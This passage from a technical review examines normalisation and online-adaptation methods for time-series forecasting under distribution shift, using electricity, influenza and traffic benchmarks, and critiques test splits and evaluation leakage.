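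SAN improves on the plain backbone in all four rows, though only slightly for DLinear. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem it addresses with an energy record whose mean rises from 0.75 in the lookback window to 1.5 in the horizon. They mention holidays and temperature spikes as possible causes of such changes. SAN can forecast such a rise only if the daily means in the window contain some sign of it. A cold spell that starts after the forecast is made leaves no such sign, and only a weather forecast would help.

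For existing clients, then, scaling by client is the first step, and RevIN needs to earn its place on the chosen backbone.

### Lockdowns and energy prices

The Electricity record ends in 2014, although Liu et al. and Ye et al. date it to 2016–2019. It predates the 2020 lockdowns and the 2022 energy crisis, so the gains above don't measure how well a method forecasts through such shocks.

With the past 168 hours as input, RevIN would adjust within a week if high prices led a household to use 10 per cent less electricity at every hour. It could not correct a change in the daily pattern of use, such as a household turning off its electric heating only in the evening.

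A lockdown can also change the shape of the week. For example, an office might normally use 100 kWh an hour on weekdays and 60 at weekends, with a weekly mean of 88.6, but use 60 every day in a lockdown. After a week, the window mean is 60 and RevIN has the right level, but the forecast also depends on how the backbone models the weekly pattern. A backbone that mostly copies the same hour of the previous week will correctly forecast about 60 on Monday without retraining. One that has learned from the calendar that Mondays are 11.4 kWh above the weekly mean will forecast about 71. Methods with learned offsets for each hour and weekday, such as APT and PAMod, are exposed to this error because their offsets stay fixed after training.

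A supplier without lockdown data can run a rough test on public holidays and the weeks around Christmas, when offices use electricity on weekdays as they do on Sundays. A frozen model that overestimates demand on those days in past records is likely to do the same in a lockdown. Accurate forecasts for those days are weaker evidence that the model would be accurate in a lockdown, because a holiday lasts only a few days and happens every year, so the model may have learned the pattern from its training data.

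## Checking the gain on epidemic data

The influenza data have produced some of the largest reported gains from window normalisation. Zhao and colleagues used 36 past weeks of the ILI dataset to forecast one series 24, 36, 48 and 60 weeks ahead. They standardised the data first, so their baseline without any correction already includes standard normalisation. Their main comparison uses Crossformer, a transformer that does not normalise each window. These are averages over the four horizons:

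| Added to Crossformer | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.705 | 1.704 |
| EIIL, a general method for concept drift | 2.036 | 1.159 |
| RevIN | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| Non-stationary Transformer | 0.781 | 0.688 |
| SAN | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| ShifTS | 0.668 | 0.613 |

RevIN cut the MSE by 78 per cent. ShifTS, which combines RevIN with a correction for changing links between series, reduced it a little further, so RevIN accounts for about 95 per cent of ShifTS's total reduction. EIIL was the best of four general methods that look for relationships that hold throughout the training data. Adding it to RevIN lowered the MSE by 2 per cent.

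Crossformer's MAE and MSE suggest that RevIN mainly corrected a bias. If all of Crossformer's errors were in the same direction, its bias would equal its MAE, 1.704 training standard deviations. The square of that is 2.90, almost exactly the 2.89 that RevIN removed from the MSE. A large bias is likely, because normally distributed errors centred on zero would give an MAE of only about 1.54 at this MSE. The frozen line made the same error, as it kept forecasting too close to the old mean.

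The gain depends strongly on the backbone:

| Backbone | MSE alone | MSE with ShifTS |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 4.58 | 0.99 |
| Pyraformer | 4.52 | 0.84 |
| Crossformer | 3.70 | 0.67 |
| iTransformer | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| TimeMixer | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| PatchTST | 0.76 | 0.67 |

PatchTST and iTransformer include their own normalisation of each window. PatchTST alone is more accurate than Crossformer with RevIN, and ShifTS improves on PatchTST by 12 per cent. Anyone starting from a recent backbone can therefore expect a gain of about that size at most, rather than the 82 per cent that ShifTS achieves with Crossformer. The comparison also lacks a seasonal baseline that repeats last year's values.

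### Dish-TS and the patient total

Fan and colleagues tested Dish-TS on all seven channels of the same dataset, again unscaled and with a lookback window as long as the horizon. The MSEs below are in units of 100 billion:

| Length in weeks | Informer | + Dish-TS | Autoformer | + Dish-TS | N-BEATS | + Dish-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.009 | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| 60 | 1.999 | 0.060 | 0.107 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
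| 96 | 2.009 | 0.130 | 0.203 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.077 |

At length 96, Dish-TS almost halves Autoformer's error. It reduces N-BEATS's error by 10 per cent at that length and by no more than 5 per cent at shorter ones. N-BEATS without Dish-TS is still more accurate than Autoformer with it. Fan and colleagues did not run RevIN on this dataset, so these results cannot show whether RevIN or Dish-TS suits it better.

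The channels differ greatly in size, because some are patient counts and others are proportions. If a single channel had an error of E every week and the other six had almost none, the MSE would be E²/7 and the MAE E/7. For Informer at length 24, E would be 1.19 million based on the MSE and 1.20 million based on the MAE. The close match means nearly all of the error comes from one channel.

N-BEATS at length 24 has a root mean square error of about 213,000 patients. Only the total number of patients seen, whatever their complaint, is large enough to produce an error of that size. CMU Delphi's *FluView (ILINet)*, which documents a public data service for the same surveillance system, lists 771,835 patients for the first week of 2015, of whom 31,483 had an influenza-like illness. Informer's error hardly changes with the length of the window, as expected if it forecasts values near zero for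 the patient total. The gains in the table are therefore in forecasting how many people visit the reporting clinics, and they provide almost no evidence about forecasts of influenza.

### Four winters of test data

*Beyond Extrapolation* (2026) lists 617 training windows, 74 validation windows and 170 test windows for ILI. These counts are consistent with blocks of 676, 97 and 193 weeks, using 36 past weeks and a 24-week horizon. If the rows start in January 2002 and have no gaps, training ends in December 2014 and testing runs from late October 2016 to the end of June 2020.

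The end date could be somewhat later. According to OpenML, a dataset repository, the national record lacks weeks 21 to 39 in each year before 2002. If 2002 had the same gap, the 966 rows would reach November 2020. Either way, the test period contains at most four complete winters, and the last overlaps with the COVID-19 pandemic.

However, the pandemic has little weight in the score. With the record ending in June 2020, 18 test weeks fall in March 2020 or later. Weeks at the end of a record appear in fewer sliding windows than weeks in the middle, so these 18 weeks make up only 4 per cent of the scored values at a horizon of 24 weeks and 2 per cent at 60 weeks. Very large errors in those weeks could still raise the MSE, but a good ILI score is not evidence that a model can forecast through a pandemic.

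The 193 weeks contain eight non-overlapping horizons of 24 weeks and only three of 60 weeks. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) criticises the benchmark for this. The paper adds that a single national series hides differences between regions, and that public-health agencies need forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

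Small differences between models on this benchmark therefore mean little. In *Multi-resolution Time-Series Transformer for Long-term Forecasting* (2023), the new model has an average MSE of 1.504 on all seven channels, against 1.539 for PatchTST. This 2 per cent gap could easily reverse over the next four winters. *STELLA* (2025) repeats the ILI data twelvefold to make up for their scarcity, but this adds no new winters.

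Specialised influenza studies have the same shortage. The test sets in *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction* (2019) cover 2.1 to 4.5 flu seasons. Each contains 10 to 49 regions or states, but outbreaks in neighbouring regions tend to rise and fall together, so 49 states provide far fewer than 49 independent tests.

### More clinics or more illness

A count of patients with influenza-like illness is the product of three factors:

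count = clinics reporting × patients per clinic × share of patients who are ill

In the first week of 2015, 1,958 providers reported an average of 394 patients each, and 4.1 per cent of those patients were ill. If 3,000 providers had reported under otherwise identical conditions, the record would show 1.18 million patients and 48,000 cases. Both counts would be 53 per cent higher with no change in the disease, and the share of patients who were ill would still be 4.1 per cent.

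A severe season also raises the count. If the share rises from 4.1 to 6.3 per cent with the same clinics, the record again shows about 48,000 cases. The two changes look alike in a count but call for different forecasts. New clinics usually continue to report, so the level will be higher over the forecast horizon too, whereas a severe season ends in spring.

RevIN carries the level of the input window into the horizon whether that level comes from growth in reporting or a severe winter. This is right for growth in reporting, but the level is too high after a severe winter. In the terms of the road-traffic calculation, growth in reporting is part of the lasting change d, and the severe winter is part of the temporary deviation e.

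Zhao and colleagues describe their data as weekly ILI patients but do not name the column they forecast. Errors mostly in one direction fit a steadily growing count better than a percentage, which returns to a low level every summer. Some, perhaps most, of RevIN's 78 per cent gain may therefore come from correcting for growth in the surveillance network.

Dividing cases by the total number of patients seen can remove that growth before training. *ELATE* (2025) forecasts such a percentage, also adjusted for each state's population. *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) uses percentages in most of its models. Its case-count models include the logarithm of total visits as a fixed term, which has the same effect. It also leaves out every season after 2019 because COVID-19 would distort the data.

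Percentages can also mislead, most seriously in a pandemic. If the 31,483 ill patients of that week still went to a clinic but half of the other 740,352 stayed at home, the share of ill patients would rise from 4.1 to 7.8 per cent with no additional cases. A forecaster needs the counts as well as the percentage to recognise this.

### The same window before a rise and before a fall

An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. In a simple model, each infected person would infect R others within a week if everyone were susceptible. The number of new cases then follows

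next week's cases = R × (susceptible people / population) × this week's cases

With R = 2, cases rise as long as more than half of the population is susceptible and fall afterwards. The table applies this rule to two towns that start with 100 new cases:

| Town | Population | Susceptible after week 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88,200 | 46,305 | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
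| B | 1,800 | 1,350 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 222 | 192 | 125 |

In both towns, the first three weeks of cases form a straight rising line. Instance normalisation turns both windows into −1.22, 0, 1.22, so a backbone with RevIN must return the same normalised forecast for both. Yet cases in town A keep rising, while those in town B peak a week later. In week 6 both towns have 125 new cases, but the count is rising in A and falling in B. As with the series that has a ceiling, more training data cannot remove this error.

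The raw numbers distinguish the two towns. In B, cases grow by a factor of 1.5 and then 1.33, and this rapid slowdown is a sign that few susceptible people remain. In A, the factors are 1.05 and 1.048. Subtracting the mean destroys these growth factors, but scaling a window by a constant preserves them.

That suggests normalising epidemic counts by dividing each window by its mean, without subtracting anything. This gives 0.95, 1, 1.05 for town A and 0.67, 1, 1.33 for town B. The result does not depend on the number of reporting clinics, and the division preserves the growth factors. The studies in this section do not compare this rescaling with RevIN, so its value on real data is unknown.

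Real outbreaks are harder to forecast than those in these towns. Weekly counts are noisy, which makes a small change in the growth factor hard to see. R varies with the weather, school holidays and people's behaviour. The number of susceptible people also depends on immunity from earlier winters and from vaccination, and a 36-week window contains little information about that immunity.

A new variant can change the number of susceptible people without any earlier sign in the case counts. *EpiWorld* (2026) trains its epidemic model on US COVID-19 data from December 2020 to September 2021, when the Alpha and Delta variants spread, and tests it on the Omicron wave of January 2022. Omicron escaped existing immunity, passed more quickly from person to person and caused milder illness, and the training data contain none of these changes. In the equation above, immune escape raises the number of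 susceptible people and faster transmission shortens the time step. Both are conditional shifts, which rescaling past case counts cannot correct.

The argument applies most directly to forecasts a few weeks ahead. At the benchmark's horizons of 24 to 60 weeks, the current outbreak is usually over before the forecast ends. A model then does well if it gets the level and timing of the next season roughly right, which partly explains why correcting the level helps so much at these horizons.

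### Models trained before the pandemic

Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, trained forecasters on influenza data from 2009–2020 and tested them on 2021–2026. They also kept a test block from the earlier period, so their experiment has the before-and-after form that the usual split lacks. Each model received 24 past weeks. The backbones were a convolutional network (TCN), Autoformer and GPT4TS, which adapts a pretrained language model to time series. The table gives the MSE of each frozen model in the earlier and the later test period:

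| Backbone | 24 weeks ahead | 48 weeks ahead | 72 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 5.81 → 38.18 | 3.22 → 11.57 | 8.19 → 32.08 |
| Autoformer | 3.39 → 15.76 | 8.13 → 15.49 | 8.60 → 15.56 |
| GPT4TS | 2.39 → 4.74 | 1.98 → 4.22 | 2.19 → 5.03 |

The error rose in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.8 to 6.6. GPT4TS had the lowest error in both periods, and its error roughly doubled at every horizon. Its original design normalises each window, which may have helped, but it also uses a pretrained network, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

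These factors do not measure ageing alone, because the study includes no backbone retrained on recent data. The earlier period is also not entirely free of COVID-19, since it includes 2020. The results are noisy too. In both periods, TCN was more accurate 48 weeks ahead than 24, which suggests that its training varied considerably from run to run.

Huang and colleagues propose freezing the backbone and continually updating a small correction to its forecasts. This lowered the error after 2020 by 29 to 93 per cent. It also cut TCN's 24-week error in the earlier period from 5.81 to 1.18, so part of the gain comes from repairing a poorly trained backbone rather than adapting to the pandemic. The main experiments supply the outcomes one step after the forecast, whereas in practice the full outcome of a 24-week forecast takes 24 weeks to arrive.

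*Steering a Historical Disease Forecasting Model Under a Pandemic* (2020) addressed the same problem earlier, while the pandemic was under way. It adapts EpiDeep, a neural network for influenza forecasting, to data contaminated by COVID-19. Once both diseases contribute to the reported percentage, the same reading no longer indicates the same level of influenza. The study therefore adds other data sources, including COVID-19 case records, test availability, volunteer-reported symptoms and social media. These can help tell the two diseases apart, whereas RevIN would only rescale their sum.

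### Forecasts one to four weeks ahead

In the United States, research teams submit epidemic forecasts to shared platforms called hubs, such as the CDC's FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Jafari and colleagues adopt the hubs' horizon of one to four weeks and compare 17 neural models on weekly ILI percentages from ten US regions. Their data extend into early 2025. Clinics often report late, so they give each model only the values that were available on the date of the forecast. They scale each region by its median and interquartile range in the training data. These are some of their MSEs for later weeks in the same regions, along with ARIMA, a classical statistical model:

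| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average, weeks 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| TimesNet | 0.278 | 1.155 | 0.737 |
| iTransformer | 0.162 | 0.784 | 0.471 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

The LSTM is a much older recurrent network, and MultiFoundationCore is the researchers' own combination of several pretrained forecasters. PatchTST beats the LSTM by only 2 per cent, and iTransformer loses to it, although both transformers include window normalisation. On the national benchmark, the backbones that normalise had about a fifth of the error of those that don't. Here the horizon is short and the target is a percentage, which growth in the clinic network affects much less. Both differences leave less level error for normalisation to remove.

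Normalisation may matter more for regions that were not in the training data. When Jafari and colleagues held out whole regions, PatchTST's average error was 0.449, close to its 0.439 on the training regions, while the LSTM's rose to 0.609. This resembles the result for new electricity clients, where RevIN helped most, but the two networks differ in much more than normalisation.

When Jafari and colleagues retrained PatchTST from scratch after every 200, 100, 50 or 10 forecast steps, the average MSE fell only slightly, from 0.439 at the longest interval to 0.422 at the shortest. The model they trained only once also scored 0.439, so the test period probably has no more than about 200 weeks and begins in 2021 or later. If so, the model trained once had only about 4 per cent more error than the one retrained every 10 steps, in years after the pandemic began. Because this estimate compares two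 models on the same weeks, it is a cleaner measure of ageing than the doubling that Huang and colleagues report for GPT4TS. It holds only for forecasts up to four weeks ahead, where the latest values matter most.

Training PatchTST first on influenza hospitalisations, a related dataset, helped somewhat more, lowering its average MSE to 0.412. The hospital records cover only about three seasons, but they are limited to laboratory-confirmed cases, so other respiratory infections do not inflate them.

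Neither Huang and colleagues nor Jafari and colleagues test RevIN or Dish-TS as a separate component. A direct test would use one backbone, with and without each method, to forecast the regional percentages one to four weeks ahead, and would include a winter that differs sharply from those in the training data.

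## Adapting when the relation between past and future changes

Suppose a household uses 2, 4, 8 and 4 kWh in the four quarters of a day. Its peak then moves from the afternoon to the morning, so the day becomes 2, 8, 4 and 4. Both days have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.18, so instance normalisation adjusts them identically and does not correct for the change. A backbone that has stored the old pattern in its weights still forecasts an afternoon peak, with an MSE of 8. Even the best shift and scale, chosen with hindsight, would lower the MSE only to 4.6, slightly below the 4.75 of a flat forecast of 4.5.

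A backbone that mostly copies the previous day recovers after one day, because its window then contains the new pattern. Copying doesn't help when the window holds no trace of the change. Suppose a town's electricity demand used to be 100 plus 2 for every degree below 15 °C, and new heat pumps raise the 2 to 5. After a mild week at 15 °C, every value in the window is 100 with or without the heat pumps, but a day at 5 °C now brings a demand of 150 instead of 120. A frozen model gives the same forecast in both cases because its inputs are the same, even if they include a perfect weather forecast. A virus variant that spreads faster causes the same problem for an epidemic forecaster.

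One way out is to find other series whose link with the target stays steady. Another is to learn new parameters from new outcomes.

### How ShifTS looks for links that last

ShifTS, the framework of Zhao and colleagues, uses outside series to help forecast the target, in four steps:

1. Normalise the lookback windows of the target and the outside series with RevIN.
2. Run the backbone, which forecasts the target and also a surrogate for each outside series, H steps long.
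3. Pass the surrogates through a small network and add its output to the target forecast.
4. Denormalise the result.

During training, soft attention masking (SAM) sets the target values for the surrogates. It joins the L past and H future values of an outside series and cuts them into L + 1 overlapping slices of length H, each starting one step after the previous one. SAM applies softmax to the slices' learned weights, sets those below the average to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The surrogate is the weighted sum of the slices. For example, if three slices have weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 after softmax, the average is 0.33, so the last slice drops out and the other two get weights of 0.56 and 0.44.

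The weights are the same for every window, so the surrogate is a fixed weighted average of the outside series at different delays. Zhao and colleagues reason that a delay with a high weight across the whole training period has a lasting link with the target. Some slices contain future values that are unavailable when the model is in use, so the backbone has to forecast the surrogate.

The training loss adds the error of the surrogate forecasts to the error of the target forecast. In the published pseudo-code, SAM's weights affect only the surrogate error, so training favours slices that are easy to forecast. With 96 past values and a horizon of 96, one slice is the lookback window itself, which the backbone could reproduce perfectly even if that slice had no link with the target. The evidence that ShifTS finds stable links therefore has to come from its accuracy.

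Most of that accuracy comes from RevIN, as it did on the influenza data. These are average MSEs with the Crossformer backbone:

| Dataset | Crossformer alone | With RevIN | With ShifTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 0.819 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| ETTh1 | 0.254 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| ETTh2 | 0.937 | 0.205 | 0.194 |

On Exchange, RevIN accounts for about 99 per cent of the reduction in error. SAN alone has a lower error there than ShifTS (0.415), and replacing RevIN with SAN inside ShifTS lowers the error only to 0.407. The gains were larger on datasets where the future values of the outside series carried more information about the target.

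Zhao and colleagues also removed each part of ShifTS in turn on Exchange, at a horizon of 96 and with three backbones. They report the results in a chart without numerical values. The full method had the lowest error with every backbone. RevIN alone helped more than SAM alone for Crossformer, but less for PatchTST and iTransformer.

They conclude that a model must deal with marginal shift before conditional shift, because the relation between past and future is hard to learn while the level of the series keeps moving. The frozen line 40 + 0.6x is an example. The results on Exchange are consistent with this, since four general methods for conditional shift, used without normalisation, had errors of 0.821 to 0.846, no better than Crossformer alone.

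The ablation is weaker support. PatchTST and iTransformer already normalise each window, so for these models it only replaced one window normalisation with a very similar one. The ablation also covers only one dataset and one horizon.

### Outcomes arrive H steps late

ShifTS stays frozen after training, so it cannot respond if a relation it learned changes afterwards. Updating its parameters would require observed outcomes, which arrive late. *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Zhao and Shen, 2024) gives the example of a model with a horizon of 3 that forecasts steps 6, 7 and 8 at step 5, so the last outcome arrives at step 8. With a horizon of H, the newest complete training example at time t is therefore the one whose forecast began at t − H.

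Several earlier studies updated their models with the example from t − 1 instead. With a horizon of 96, that example contains 95 of the 96 values the model is about to forecast, so the update trains the model on most of the answers. Zhao and Shen ran three models both ways. These are the MSEs on ETTm1 at a horizon of 96:

| Model | Updated with future values | Updated with known outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
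| FSNet | 0.706 | 1.003 |
| OneNet | 0.189 | 1.040 |
| PatchTST | 0.236 | 0.674 |

FSNet is a convolutional network with parts that adapt quickly, and OneNet combines the forecasts of two models, using weights that change over time. Of the three, OneNet had the lowest error with the leak and the highest without it.

Zhao and Shen report that removing the leak increases MSE by an average of 107 per cent over five datasets and three horizons. The plain mean of the 45 increases they list is higher, about 180 per cent, because OneNet's increases are so large.

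The leak also shows up as an error that barely changes with the forecast horizon. With the leak, PatchTST's error on ETTm1 is 0.245 at 24 steps, 0.240 at 48 and 0.236 at 96, whereas without it the error rises from 0.455 to 0.598 and 0.674. Forecasts further ahead are normally harder, so an error that stays flat across horizons in an online experiment is a reason to check the protocol.

The delay also limits how quickly any method can learn a new pattern. If an hourly model uses 168 past values and a horizon of 96, it takes 264 hours (11 days) after the change to collect the first training example made up entirely of new data.

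### Four ways to update a deployed model

Two of the approaches below retrain a single model. Two others are EvoMSN, from *Evolving Multi-Scale Normalization for Time Series Forecasting under Distribution Shifts* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the Continuous Evolution Pool of Zhan and colleagues.

| Approach | Trigger | Data needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | the calendar | a recent training set with outcomes | one full training run per period |
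| Drift detection, then adaptation | an alarm from a monitored quantity | a reference period, then new training examples | false alarms and missed changes |
| EvoMSN | every new example | the latest outcomes | a parameter update at each step, and one backbone run per time scale |
| Continuous Evolution Pool | a window mean far from that of the nearest stored model | a running mean and standard deviation per model, and the latest outcomes | one copy of the network per stored pattern |

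### What the retraining data must contain

The earlier comparisons of retraining schedules found small losses on stable data and large ones where the series changed a lot. A separate question is which data the new training run needs. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, provide evidence from 716 traffic sensors in San Diego, where weekend traffic follows a different pattern from weekday traffic. They trained the same network, Graph WaveNet, on different sets of days and measured its mean absolute error at weekends, in vehicles per 15 minutes:

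| Training data | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| All weekdays | 24.7 |
| Weekdays only, as many examples as there are weekend ones | 29.3 |
| Weekends only | 15.6 |
| A random sample of all days, the same size | 15.4 |

Training on the small sample that included weekends worked far better than training on the much larger set of weekdays. If a model were retrained on a full year of data one week into a lockdown, only about 2 per cent of its training examples would show the new pattern, so it would mostly learn the old one. Giving recent examples more weight, or waiting for more of them, would help. The San Diego experiment doesn't show how many days of a new pattern are enough, because its weekends recur every week.

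Retraining itself was cheap here. One run of Graph WaveNet took 2.2 hours on one graphics processor.

### Alarms that track the wrong quantity

A detector can avoid unnecessary retraining, as it often did in the forecasts for ING, but only if its signal rises when forecasts get worse. Bishi and colleagues tested whether the Wasserstein distance between two sets of raw readings does this. This distance is the average gap between corresponding readings after each set is sorted by size. They used two frozen pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which normalise each window.

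On the San Diego data, weekends were closest to the reference period, with a distance of 55 vehicles, yet error rose by 29 per cent for Chronos-2 and 8 per cent for TimesFM. Off-peak hours were furthest, at 142, and error there fell by about a third. Across nine such comparisons on three datasets, distance and loss of accuracy were not significantly correlated (correlation −0.47, p = 0.20). Measuring the distance on normalised windows did not help.

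This is partly because window normalisation cancels a change of level, which the distance counts in full. The result also depends partly on how hard each period is to forecast, because off-peak traffic is low and so are its absolute errors. When Bishi and colleagues measured each model's loss of skill relative to a historical average, the correlation was close to zero.

An alarm based on forecast error is more direct, but it is delayed until the outcomes are known. The first steps of each forecast can give an earlier warning because their outcomes arrive first, but they may understate the problem. On San Diego weekends, Chronos-2's loss of accuracy grew with the lead time and reached 51 per cent at three hours.

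### Updating the normaliser at every step

EvoMSN extends SAN by using several slice lengths, set by the strongest cycles in the training data. For each length, a small network forecasts the statistics of the future slices, and the backbone forecasts the normalised series. EvoMSN then averages the denormalised forecasts, giving more weight to the cycles that are strongest in the current window. Four slice lengths worked best in most tests.

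Offline training has the same two stages as SAN's. Once the model is in use, new examples alternately update the statistics networks and the backbone, and whichever is not being updated stays fixed.

Qin and colleagues used DLinear to test the updates separately. On Exchange at a horizon of 336 days, the MSE was 1.203 with no updating, 1.110 with only the backbone updated, 0.898 with only the statistics networks updated and 0.220 with both updated. With TimesNet, EvoMSN also beat SAN, RevIN and Dish-TS on all six datasets, even though the backbones of all four methods received online updates.

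These figures probably include the leak. Qin and colleagues adopt FSNet's optimisation set-up and update after each forecast, and they mention no delay. Their errors also barely change with the forecast horizon, which is a sign of the leak. On ETTm1, TimesNet with EvoMSN has an MSE of 0.109 at 96 steps, 0.101 at 192 and 0.102 at 336. Even the ranking of the four normalisation methods is uncertain, because OneNet fell so far once the leak was removed. Updating the normaliser together with the backbone may still be a sound idea, but it needs to be tested with the delay.

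### Keeping a model for each pattern

Updating one model continually can overwrite what it has learned. If a winter pattern disappears for eight months, the model may have to learn it again the next winter. The Continuous Evolution Pool therefore stores several copies of the backbone, each with a running mean and standard deviation of the windows it has handled. The pool keeps no raw data.

For each new window, the pool picks the copy with the nearest statistics. If the window's mean differs from that copy's mean by more than three of the copy's standard deviations, the pool duplicates the copy and trains the duplicate on the new pattern. Only the chosen copy is trained on the outcomes, so the others retain the patterns they learned earlier. A new copy must process 15 windows before the pool can duplicate it.

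Zhan and colleagues account for the delay by moving forward H steps between forecasts. They tested one channel from each of eight datasets, using 60 past values and horizons of 30 and 60. The pool lowered the MSE in 47 of 56 combinations of backbone and dataset, by 3.5 per cent on average. The gains were largest for TCN, at 24 per cent on Exchange and 18 per cent on ETTm1. On Traffic, the pool did not change the error for any of the seven backbones, because no window crossed the threshold.

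FSNet and OneNet did badly on Exchange in the same test, with MSEs of 3.486 and 1.130, compared with 0.542 for TCN alone and 0.412 for TCN with the pool.

Because the trigger depends only on the window mean, the pool responds to conditional shift only when the level changes as well. When the household's peak moved to the morning, for example, the mean stayed at 4.5, so the pool would not create a new model. RevIN handles a pure change of level with less computation. The pool's gains were smaller with PatchTST and iTransformer (at most 7 per cent), which suggests that normalisation had already corrected much of the shift.

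The default settings would also lose a yearly pattern. The pool deletes a copy once it has been idle for more than 1.5 times as many forecasts as it has made. A copy that makes one forecast every 60 hours through a 90-day winter makes 36 forecasts. It can then stay idle for 54 more, or 135 days, but the next winter begins after about 275 days. Zhan and colleagues advise raising the limit for patterns that recur after long gaps. Deletion had almost no effect on average accuracy in their tests.

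### Online methods without the leak

The most recent comparison that enforces the delay comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmix Drift*. They trained each model on an early part of the data and then updated it through the remainder. These are MSEs for PatchTST at a horizon of 96:

| Method | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 6.178 | 0.769 | 1.311 | 6.042 | 0.403 |
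| Plain update | 5.770 | 0.674 | 1.261 | 5.791 | 0.398 |
| OneNet | 6.044 | 0.788 | 1.319 | 5.767 | 0.387 |
| DSOF | 6.150 | 0.974 | 1.975 | 10.110 | 0.534 |
| PROCEED | 6.828 | 0.705 | 1.262 | 5.656 | 0.376 |
| Unmix Drift | 6.032 | 0.671 | 1.260 | 5.642 | 0.356 |

A plain update takes one gradient step on the newest complete example, meaning one whose outcomes are all known. DSOF fills in missing outcomes with the model's own estimates. Zhao and Shen's PROCEED adjusts the parameters before the outcomes arrive. It compares the current window with the newest complete example and turns the difference into scaling factors for the parameters. Unmix Drift splits that difference into two learned components before combining them.

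Plain updating reduced error relative to the frozen model in all 30 settings with PatchTST and iTransformer, by 5 to 27 per cent on the two ETT datasets and by at most 8 per cent on Weather, 4 per cent on Electricity and 2 per cent on Traffic. More complicated methods were less dependable. DSOF was worse than the frozen PatchTST in 13 of 15 settings, and PROCEED was worse on ETTh2 at the longest horizon. *Act Now* (2024) also warns that, without the leak, online updating can make forecasts less accurate.

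Unmix Drift beat PROCEED in 44 of 45 settings, by 2.7 per cent on average. Its largest reported gain, 12 per cent for TCN on Traffic, is doubtful because PROCEED's three error values there are identical to DSOF's, which suggests a copying mistake.

The comparison is also not fully independent. Its figures for FSNet, OneNet with TCN, and plain updating with PatchTST match those of Zhao and Shen to three decimal places, so they probably come from the same runs.

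In that earlier set-up, training used only the first 20 per cent of each dataset. For Electricity that is about seven months, so the training data left out part of the year. Some of the gain from updating therefore comes from learning the missing seasons. A model trained on several years would gain less from updating.

Computing time is a small obstacle. With PatchTST on the Electricity dataset, where readings are an hour apart, a forecast and update took 19 milliseconds with plain updating, 31 with PROCEED and 33 with Unmix Drift.

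### Pretrained models after a drift

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on many different series. It can forecast a new series from its recent values without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. *CLOUDADV* (2026), a study of computing workloads, argues that such a model needs no retraining trigger because it has no parameters fitted to the series that could go out of date. But its parameters still reflect its pretraining data, and in experiments reported in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025), zero-shot accuracy depended heavily on how closely the new series resembled that data.

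Chronos-2 and TimesFM normalise each window, and their error stayed level or fell in seven of the nine shifts that Bishi and colleagues tested. San Diego weekends were an exception, and almost all of Chronos-2's loss of accuracy there came on Saturdays, when its error was 67 per cent higher than on weekdays. A likely reason is that the window covered 128 hours, so the input for a Saturday forecast contained no earlier Saturday, whereas the input for a Sunday forecast included Saturday.

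Bishi and colleagues tried several repairs for these weekends:

| Model | Weekend error, vehicles per 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, frozen | 26.1 |
| Chronos-2, adapted to each window without outcomes | 27.8 |
| TimesFM, frozen | 23.8 |
| Historical average | 21.6 |
| Graph WaveNet with window normalisation | 27.9 |
| Graph WaveNet, ordinary training on all days | 16.2 |

The adaptation lowered the weekday training loss by 13 per cent, improving the pattern the model already handled well, but it made weekend forecasts worse. Window normalisation narrowed Graph WaveNet's gap between weekdays and weekends from 43 to 26 per cent, but its weekend error remained high. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average at weekends beat both frozen models over the whole test period. Switching models this way works only when the calendar can identify the pattern in advance and past examples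 of it exist.

Zhan and colleagues compared three foundation models with small networks that kept learning. iTransformer with the pool had a lower MSE than TimesFM 2.5 on five of eight datasets, including 0.256 against 0.355 on Electricity, and a higher one on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Exchange. Its average size was 1.1 MB, against 882 MB for TimesFM. The pool contributed little, because iTransformer without it also beat TimesFM on the same five datasets. The input of 60 past values was also short for hourly data, covering only two and a half days.

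Old benchmarks can overstate the accuracy of foundation models, since the pretraining data may include the test period. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) discusses an experiment in which 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for a model called Moirai came from the held-out test data. The leak lowered the average percentage error of the largest version by 34 points. Recent pretraining data may also cover the 2020 lockdowns, so a good forecast for that period would not show that the model can cope with a new shock.

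*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring forecasts made before the true values exist. On ten live datasets, including weather, river flow and market prices, most foundation models beat classical methods such as ARIMA, and TimesFM 2.5 had the best average rank on squared error. But the models made similar errors when a series changed suddenly. Several underestimated a sharp rise in air pollution, and all the highlighted forecasts stayed too high when the flow of the Potomac River fell quickly.

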